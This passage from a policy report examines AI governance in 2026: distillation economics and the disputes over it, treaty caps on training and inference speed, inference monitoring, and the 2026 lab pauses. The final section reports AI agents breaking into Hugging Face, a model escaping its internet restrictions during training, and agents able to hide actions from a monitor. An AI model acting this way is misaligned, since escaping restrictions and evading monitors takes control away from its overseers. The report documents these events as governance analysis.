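| Student, 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion (Llama) | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

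The smallest student beat GPT-4o only in mathematics. It did much worse at programming, and its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. The larger students came closer to R1 on everything.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without learning from a larger one. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on the science test and 40.2% on programming, well below the distilled model of the same size on all three. In earlier experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning had not meaningfully improved AIME scores, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer.

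The distillation itself was very cheap. R1 generated about 8,800 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems. If all 800,000 samples were that long and DeepSeek went through them three times, training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is around half a per cent of the compute used for R1's own post-training, and would cost about $9,000 at the compute prices used earlier.

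This undercuts a ban in MIRI's draft treaty on putting older models through post-training like R1's. Based on compute alone, the draft would let anyone copy the result of that post-training into an older model without approval, because the run stays below the 10²² FLOP at which approval is required. Sixteen unregistered H100s could finish the run in one to two weeks, depending on their efficiency. The run would fall even further below the threshold set by the EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning.

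But the $9,000 covers only the last step. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba pretrained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already more than MIRI's cap. Distillation was cheap because somebody else had paid to train the teacher and pretrain the student, and had published the student's parameters.

### How much ability carries over

Distillation from later models has needed fewer examples. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes distilling a trillion-parameter reasoning model into Qwen and Llama models of 32 and 70 billion parameters. Students trained on 100,000 of its traces consistently beat those trained on 800,000 from R1. The model's developers credit the clearer, step-by-step structure of their traces, but they were testing their own product, and a stronger teacher may explain part of the difference.

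Small student models still do poorly on harder problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The student's score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with only 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On competition problems, it scored between 12% and 16% with the traces and 11% with questions and answers alone. R1, which is older than any of the three teachers, solved 97% of a selection from the same competition set. The large gain on word problems may also overstate the benefit of distillation, since a score below 1% on school arithmetic suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form before fine-tuning.

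Hiding the reasoning weakens distillation without preventing it. In the same experiments, summaries still helped the student, though less than full traces, and bare answers generally helped least. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student on records of a stronger model using websites. The student completed 41.5% of its test tasks after learning from the full reasoning and actions, 33.6% after learning from the actions alone, and 26.8% when each passage of reasoning was cut off after 250 characters. Showing truncated reasoning would still protect a company no better than hiding it, because anyone collecting the outputs could delete the fragments and get back to 33.6%.

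It is also unclear how much a student model learns to reason and how much it only imitates the appearance of reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether distilled models can complete a solution when given its beginning. Success shows how a model behaves, as the paper acknowledges, but not how it represents the reasoning internally. For a regulator worried about misuse, the difference between reasoning and imitation matters mainly on unfamiliar problems, where imitation is more likely to fail.

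### The disputes of 2026

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers by training on their models' outputs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

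These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It says it has high confidence in the attribution and that other companies confirmed some of it. If the counts are right, and assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. That is too little to replace pretraining but plenty for post-training, since even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges outnumber the traces used in *Ring-Zero*.

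Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations, and that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. DeepSeek's paper, however, states that the pretraining data for R1's base model was ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. The base model may still have learned from them indirectly. Any developer that trains on the public web now does some distillation by accident, and a ban would have to distinguish this from deliberate distillation.

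The White House sided with the companies. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in a memo, also in April, that foreign distillers could sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost and strip out safety measures. According to The Indian Express, Amodei made action against unauthorised distillation part of his plan for slowing frontier development in September. He fears that Chinese developers would otherwise catch up cheaply while American ones held back.

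### Why open models are only months behind

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the strongest open model then available and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's central score had to be strictly higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

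The true gap is probably longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that closed developers do not always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, points out that a single figure hides differences between subjects. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

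Even seven months is short for a regulator, and the open models that close the gap have used much less compute:

| Model | Parameters published? | Release | Training FLOP | Epoch capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | no | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶, speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | no | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot | yes | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

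By these estimates, Moonshot matched Grok 4 half a year later with about a ninetieth of the compute. Neither open model reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, is just below it at 9.7 × 10²⁴.

Distillation is one of several advantages that help followers catch up. Anthropic writes that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. But followers can also read published research, hire experienced people and avoid experiments that have already failed for others. General improvements in algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an older model, whether or not anyone copies it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists both talent and distillation as ways for developers with a tenth of the compute to compete.

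DeepSeek's own results are also evidence that distillation alone does not explain the lag. Reinforcement learning alone, with no traces from a teacher model, raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from 15.6% to 77.9%, although the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data may have helped. To measure how much of the lag distillation explains, researchers would need two versions of one model, one trained with a rival's outputs and one without. The accusations show at most that developers thought the outputs were worth collecting.

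### Whether capping teachers limits students

If a student model can learn only what its teacher can do, a cap on the strongest models also limits all the small runs below it. Governments could then ignore distillation and concentrate on a few companies. Some evidence suggests that students do depend on their teachers in this way. When Anthropic released a new Claude during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It probably would not have done so if it could still have learned as much from the old one. DeepSeek, too, concludes that distillation is economical but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

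A cap on frontier training works best against abilities that no model yet has. If it prevented the first model able to design a new pathogen, it would also prevent copies of that model. It works poorly against existing abilities if, as in MIRI's proposed treaty, existing models remain available to distil from. The best model trained before the cap then becomes the effective ceiling, and smaller models can keep approaching it for years. At recent rates, open models would reach today's closed frontier within about seven months if the training runs they needed were legal. A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed nearly all such runs so far. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would forbid new base models above that limit but still let people distil into old ones.

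Some of those existing abilities are worrying. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Nobody has shown that Z.ai got this ability by distillation, but the model's parameters are public, so anyone can now distill it into another model.

A student model can also overtake its teacher through further training. In mathematics, programming and much of cybersecurity, a computer can check whether an answer works, so the student can learn from those checks and is no longer limited by its teacher's ability. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its student models substantially but left that work to others.

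The distilled students' results suggest that they could still improve. When the 32-billion-parameter student attempted each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. The 70-billion-parameter student scored 86.7% this way, the same as R1 using the same method. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth about three points. Still, the students could evidently produce better answers than they usually gave, and a developer could train them on those answers.

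Repeated copying can lose or gain ability, depending on how much the developer improves each student before using it as the next teacher. Suppose, for illustration, that each student keeps 90% of its teacher's ability on some scale. After three rounds of copying alone, 73% would remain. If the developer also trained each student further between rounds, an improvement of just over 11% per round would offset the loss, and a larger one would make each student stronger than the last.

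DeepSeek trained R1 from a single base model in repeated rounds, alternating between reinforcement learning and training on selected outputs, many from the model's own earlier versions. From R1-Zero to the final R1, the share of hard programming problems solved doubled from 17% to 34%, while the score on AIME, a math competition, rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. Answers in both subjects can be checked, but the gain was small in math, where the model was already strong, so it would be wrong to expect unlimited growth from repeated rounds. Where no reliable check exists, as in much of biology, each round may also pass on mistakes from the model that produced the training outputs.

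A student can also have several teachers. If one model is best at programming and another at chemistry, a student of both could be more capable overall than either, even if it learned nothing that its teachers didn't already know. Capping teachers therefore limits students least in subjects where answers can be checked, including cyberattacks. A limit on post-training compute like MIRI's would restrict the further training but not the copying.

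### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled copies directly. As first passed, its RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

The clause would not have covered any of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. R1 used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it was not a frontier model. At the prices used here, $5 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 500 times the estimated compute used to distill R1 into the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even with pretraining included, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model would have cost less than $4 million.

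It would also have missed most newcomers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists spending $5 million on distillation as one criterion for a large developer, but the Act's main duties applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause would mostly have covered smaller, cheaper versions of big companies' own models. That was still useful, because a company could not have avoided its duties for a product by distilling it first.

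The 2026 amendments dropped the clause. They adopted California's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers. A small model distilled from a large one now falls outside New York's law unless its own training, including fine-tuning, exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

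Lowering the cost threshold would not have fixed the clause, because distillation is too cheap for its cost to separate the dangerous cases from the rest. A $5,000 threshold would have covered DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, along with a great many university projects and ordinary commercial models distilled from stronger ones.

### Policing the teacher's customers

That leaves the teacher model's outputs as the place to intervene, and customers pay for those outputs. Anthropic, for example, monitors traffic for signs of distillation and shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It has tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training a student model without making them worse for customers.

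Most of the people affected by defenses against distillation have done nothing wrong. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 ordinary customers. A company that runs Claude on thousands of similar documents a day may look much like one collecting training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts customers who need to see it, for instance to audit a decision.

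Anthropic does all this voluntarily, to protect its business as well as public safety. If a training limit relied on these measures, governments would have to require them of every company with a strong model, and of the cloud platforms that resell access. The rule would impose checks on users who have never trained a model, which a narrow limit was meant to avoid.

Those checks would not stop anyone from distilling a teacher model whose parameters are public. Anyone can run R1 privately and collect its full output probabilities as well as its text, so governments could protect future open models from copying only by stopping their release. Banning distillation altogether would do even more harm. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones to sell. Without these cheaper models, many customers would pay more for the same answers.

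## Treaty drafts that also limit how fast models run

A limit on training can miss a model that becomes dangerous because its owner uses more compute to run it. Some treaty drafters therefore limit inference too, mostly by capping its speed in FLOP/s. How much such a cap affects ordinary business depends on whether it applies to a task, a model or a whole data centre, and the drafters have not always specified which.

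### The caps in the drafts

The earliest and strictest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including GPT-4. MIRI later chose the same figure but would let people keep their existing models. Under Miotti's draft, anyone who developed or used a system trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. That much training costs about $2,200 at the prices used earlier, so the requirement would cover almost every business with a chatbot. The draft needs no speed cap because it regulates use directly.

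Miotti's later plan, *A Narrow Path* (2025), written with colleagues, allows a thousand times as much training compute but adds a speed cap. The July 2026 table in *How to Catch a GPU* lists the plan's caps as 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for speed.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the same training cap and a speed cap ten times higher, with the figures given in the chapter "How to not build AGI". Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, worries that a superhuman system could work hundreds of times faster than the people supervising it. The proposal would also require developers to report the compute of models above a lower pair of thresholds.

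| Proposal | Training cap | Training regulated above | Speed cap | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |

The limit in the last row is less firm than it looks. *How to Catch a GPU* lists 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict cap, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) introduces the figure as an example, taken from other regulatory proposals, of an initial ceiling that triggers more scrutiny. The paper does propose halting training above some threshold, which experts would revise as algorithms improve.

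Although they set no speed cap, some of their enforcement tools would still affect inference. One is offline licensing, which gives each chip a budget of operations. The chip stops when the budget runs out and can't restart until an authority renews the licence. It counts operations the same way whether it is training a model or answering a customer, so a company on monthly licences could lose its service if the authority refused to renew them. An H100 running at full capacity would use about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a version that runs in the chips' built-in software to be ready within a year, though it would be fairly easy to tamper with.

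Another of their tools, model locking, encrypts a model's parameters until an outside body approves its release. It would delay products for customers, but the developer could still use the model internally.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also question whether limiting the connections between groups of chips would allow inference to remain free. They cite research in which Google DeepMind trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If that works at the frontier, inspectors will find it harder to permit inference without watching what the chips do.

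### What the speed caps apply to

Miotti's speed cap probably applies to a data centre. The lower speed threshold in his 2025 plan is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and ControlAI, the campaign group he founded, proposes a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above the same threshold. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

The numbers also make sense as limits on equipment. A data centre running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need just over three years to reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need the same time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Besides slowing inference, the speed cap would therefore give inspectors time to notice a forbidden training run. Aguirre's pairs of thresholds work the same way but give inspectors only 116 days.

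Aguirre's cap is harder to interpret because he describes it in several ways. His main provision limits the speed of "AI model outputs", while an earlier passage refers to an AI system of connected networks and other software. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the speed as the compute used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time since the last one, but for a model in steady use they approximate it by the speed of the whole cluster running the model. Under a separate hardware check, any connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

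These descriptions match if a cluster works on one problem, but they differ by a huge factor if it serves a million unconnected users.

The revoked US executive order avoided the problem because its speed threshold covered equipment, not models. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, the order's threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applied to a single data centre with fast internal networking. Fenwick points out that developers might avoid such a rule by spreading a training run over several sites. Inference is even easier to spread, since separate conversations don't need to exchange data.

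### From FLOP/s to chips and buildings

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 100,000 of them. The table uses the earlier price of $500,000 for 16 chips and *How to Catch a GPU*'s figure of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 chips. The data centre counts are 2023 estimates cited in the same paper.

| Speed | H100s | Cost of the chips | Power | Data centres above that power |
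|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | $3 million | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | $31 million | 1 MW | no direct estimate |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | $310 million | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 100 MW | no direct estimate |

Most of the data centres in the last column held ordinary servers in 2023, so far fewer would have needed a licence. The world's stock of AI chips also limits how many data centres could reach these thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they could fill about 200 data centres at Aguirre's cap, 2,000 at Miotti's, or 20,000 at Aguirre's reporting threshold. Aguirre expects his rules to affect only a few major companies, which is plausible for the cap but doubtful for the reporting threshold.

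The conversion also depends on how many bits each number uses. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The B200 figure holds only for four-bit numbers. Reaching the same speed with sixteen-bit numbers, which the H100 figure assumes, would take roughly 400 B200s. Miotti's 2023 draft has a worse problem, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training with sixteen-bit or eight-bit operations, which wouldn't count at all on a literal reading.

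Lower thresholds are also much harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably identify data centres above 10 MW by their cooling equipment, assuming nobody is hiding the building. That power level corresponds to Miotti's cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A facility at his licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container and have the same sort of air conditioning as many shops and offices. A government could find it through sales records or informants, but probably not from the air.

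### Who would need a licence

The effects of the different readings are easiest to compare using invented examples and Aguirre's thresholds. "Regulated" means running faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and "forbidden" means running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Operation | Limit per data centre | Limit per model | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital runs an open model on 8 H100s | free | free | free |
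| A cloud data centre with 20,000 H100s runs many customers' models, none on more than 50 chips | regulated | free | free |
| A chatbot company runs one model on 200,000 H100s in ten equal data centres | regulated | forbidden | free |
| A laboratory runs agents on 5,000 H100s in one data centre, all on one AI research project | regulated | regulated | regulated |

If Miotti's thresholds applied to each data centre, both the cloud company and the chatbot company would break the law, since each site runs at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They could get under the cap by splitting each site into three. Their customers would face the same risks and probably pay more.

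A limit per model would mainly restrict popular models. Suppose a billion people each get five answers of 1,000 tokens a day from a model with a trillion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the model would run at an average of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, slightly above Aguirre's cap, even if every answer were harmless. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would lower the figure, but long reasoning would raise it. The model's developer could stay under the cap by training a slightly different second model and sending half its customers there.

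A limit per task would hardly affect ordinary customers. A single answer from the same model, at 100 tokens a second, takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A thousand agents working together at that speed would reach only a fifth of Aguirre's reporting threshold. This is the narrowest reading and the closest to his worry about machines that work too fast for their supervisors to keep up. It may allow too much, since a thousand capable agents could do a lot of harm. It also requires someone to decide which computations belong to the same task, whereas inspectors can count the chips in a building.

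### What AI companies can already measure

In September 2026, Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Ansari rated each as deployable now, ready in two or three years, needing five to ten years of research, or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on academic work and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

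For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. Companies count the tokens in each request because they bill for them, and many report reasoning tokens separately. They also identify customers, limit how fast each one can send requests, and can shut down accounts. A regulator could require all this fairly soon. But companies control their own billing records, and a rating of "deployable" doesn't mean an outsider could trust those records.

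Most of the tools that would let outsiders trust the figures are further from ready. Aguirre wants companies to start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach to every output a cryptographic proof of the compute used. Ansari classes hardware certificates for individual outputs as needing five to ten years of research. Aguirre also wants estimates of the energy used for each output, but Ansari rates monitoring this energy use as speculative because none of the four companies offers it.

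Ansari then tested each method against developers, companies that run models, users and people who modify models, each at three levels of capability. Ansari rated the methods adequate in 38 of the applicable combinations, partial in 68 and inadequate in 48. None of the twenty methods was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Under a treaty, the United States and China would each want to know whether the other was respecting a speed cap, and neither could rely on records that the other might falsify. Tools for enforcing a cap look much more useful in domestic law, where a government can punish a company for false records and most customers lack the skill to defeat the controls. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, though controls on the provider's platform may still work. Ansari's ratings cover commercial services, and someone running an open-weight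 model on their own chips could avoid most of these tools.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater scored only seven of the twenty methods and agreed on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all counted equally. In both disagreements the second rater was one step more cautious, and using those scores would reduce the number of methods rated deployable from fifteen to thirteen.

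### Why inference is hard to count

A training run has a beginning, an end and a product, but a piece of inference often has none of these. Someone who wants 10,000 attempts at a problem can make them one after another, all at once, or through a hundred accounts at different companies. The total compute is the same in each case, but the measured speed differs. Agents make it even harder to tell where one piece of inference begins or ends, because an agent may call another company's model, wait for a person, or leave notes that a different agent uses the next day.

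The measured rate also depends on the period over which it is averaged. If a laboratory runs its agents at 10²⁰ FLOP/s for an hour and then waits 23 hours for an experiment's results, its average over the day is about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Aguirre's definition divides by the time between outputs, so the rate depends on whether an output is a token, a message or a finished project.

Stored results also make it harder to measure the computation behind each answer. Providers save a model's processed version of a long document to avoid rereading it for every question. Suppose 100 employees each ask a trillion-parameter model one question about the same 100,000-token contract and get 1,000-token answers. The provider does about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of work if it saves the processed contract. If a regulator counted the reading toward every answer, the total would be fifty times higher. Counting it only once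 would let a developer do an enormous amount of computation in advance and then produce answers that appeared to need little.

Aguirre's total cap counts all the compute that could have affected an output, including compute used for training, earlier models and data preparation. A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training compute, which closes the gap left by New York's clause. But the total also includes the compute behind every AI-written input, going back to the last point where a person made a significant change. The public web is now full of AI-written text, so a small model trained on pages containing Grok 4's answers could start at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the cap, before its own training is counted. Negotiators would have to exempt this accidental learning and distinguish it from deliberate distillation.

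### What counting would cost in privacy

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Requests can reveal someone's illness, legal trouble or unpublished research, while training records describe what a company did.

Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance whatever guarantees a government gives. He replies that regulators would need only measurements of computing activity, not access to data or models. That is a good answer for a limit per data centre or per model, because total computing use reveals little about any user, but it is weaker for a limit per task. To find a large task that someone had split among several companies, a regulator would have to link accounts and keep a central record of who uses how much AI, and it might have to read the pieces to decide whether they belonged together.

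A rule requiring providers to store customers' requests would conflict with some customers' agreements. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse but lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. A hospital with such an agreement could accept a rule that preserved only token counts, but it might have to stop using the service if the rule also covered the requests themselves.

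### Narrower ways to cover inference

One compromise is to cap cumulative compute instead of speed. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP does this for a single output. If a model took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its owner could spend up to 10²⁶ more on one answer, which would keep 100,000 H100s busy for at least twelve days. Hardly any customer would come near that limit, so the rule would stop only the most extreme uses.

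Barnett considers a different limit, a budget of operations for each developer or researcher that resets at regular intervals. This avoids having to define a task, and a developer can't get around it by running slowly for longer. But a budget for a whole company would restrict how many customers it could serve, so the compute used to serve them would have to be exempt. The budget would also have to be extremely tight to slow research into better algorithms, since much of that research needs little compute.

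Governments could also regulate only very large tasks. If the threshold were 10²² FLOP, a customer would have to spend about $22,000 to reach it, enough for about five million ordinary answers from a trillion-parameter model. Providers could count each account's tokens without reading them, then ask the few customers above the threshold what they were doing. The rule would miss the $450 request described earlier, which takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover that request would also cover many companies that use agents to write software. Customers could still divide a task among providers, so the rule would work better as a reporting duty than as a ban.

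The most promising compromise is to cover only developers' internal use of their strongest models for AI research. Few companies do this at scale, the users are staff rather than private customers, and the possibility of a model speeding up the design of its successor is one of the main reasons to worry about inference. The amount of compute involved is also large enough to measure. If Anthropic spent a tenth of its $5.93 billion budget for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 on running Claude for research, that would have paid for about 68,000 H100s at $2 an hour. Together, these chips could perform nearly 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is far above Aguirre's reporting threshold and not much below his cap.

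A company could disguise automated AI research by having a subsidiary or a friendly start-up buy the inference as an ordinary customer. Inspectors would also have to separate AI research from routine programming, which often uses the same model and staff. They would not need to make that distinction or measure inference if companies instead had to test a model before anyone inside the company used it, or observe a waiting period like the one Anthropic has used. Neither requirement would limit how much research the model did afterwards, so a government that wanted to slow automated AI research would still need to track the compute used for it.

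## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic: what was stopped and what went on

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work on their strongest models while continuing to sell their existing products. The pauses were voluntary and short, but they are the closest thing so far to a trial of selective limits. In June, the US government also imposed a limit on Anthropic, but it restricted deployment instead of development.

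| Limit | Dates | What stopped | What went on | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, on Anthropic | nearly three weeks, from June | deployment of two models | training | order under export law |
| OpenAI, August | two weeks, longer for the largest run | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | smaller training runs and tests | the Hugging Face break-in, and signs of Astra's cyber ability |
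| OpenAI, September | 20 September to 1 October | training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers | a model in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic, pretraining | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | pretraining of its next frontier model | smaller-scale research | no incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic, releases | in force on 30 November | general release of new frontier models | sale of existing models | weak detection of misuse |

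### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then restored the jobs one at a time. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

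OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and trained smaller models in the meantime to test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later.

OpenAI did not announce any pause in pretraining. It considered reinforcement learning and internal use its riskiest work, because both can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A law that limited only pretraining would not have restricted either activity.

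The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI permanently ended that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) reported that the pause applied only to internal work and that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, although the quoted wording, read literally, would also cover customers' use of tools with those models.

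OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wider pause may have been shorter than that, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. It disclosed all this on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

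Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. They could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers had also left almost six weeks before the September pause began.

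### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training in response to its own incidents over the summer, Beijing Business Today reports. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he argued that AI should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers, and cooperation among governments.

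A second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and safety by then. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued.

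The company used the time to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Some of them came from the pretraining team, so the delay freed them for work that might otherwise have waited.

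Of the 2026 pauses, this one comes closest to a narrow limit on frontier training, since it holds back one very large run and leaves existing products on sale. Anthropic also restricted releases and internal use, so it evidently did not think holding back the run was enough.

Even a six-week delay matters in this industry. If the length of task that frontier models can handle grows tenfold a year, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it would grow by about 30% in six weeks for rivals who carried on. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

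METR may be able to check the delay, because Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. But the reports of 30 November relied on Amodei's word. Mowshowitz also doubts that evaluators are getting the "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, since both companies have trade secrets to protect.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

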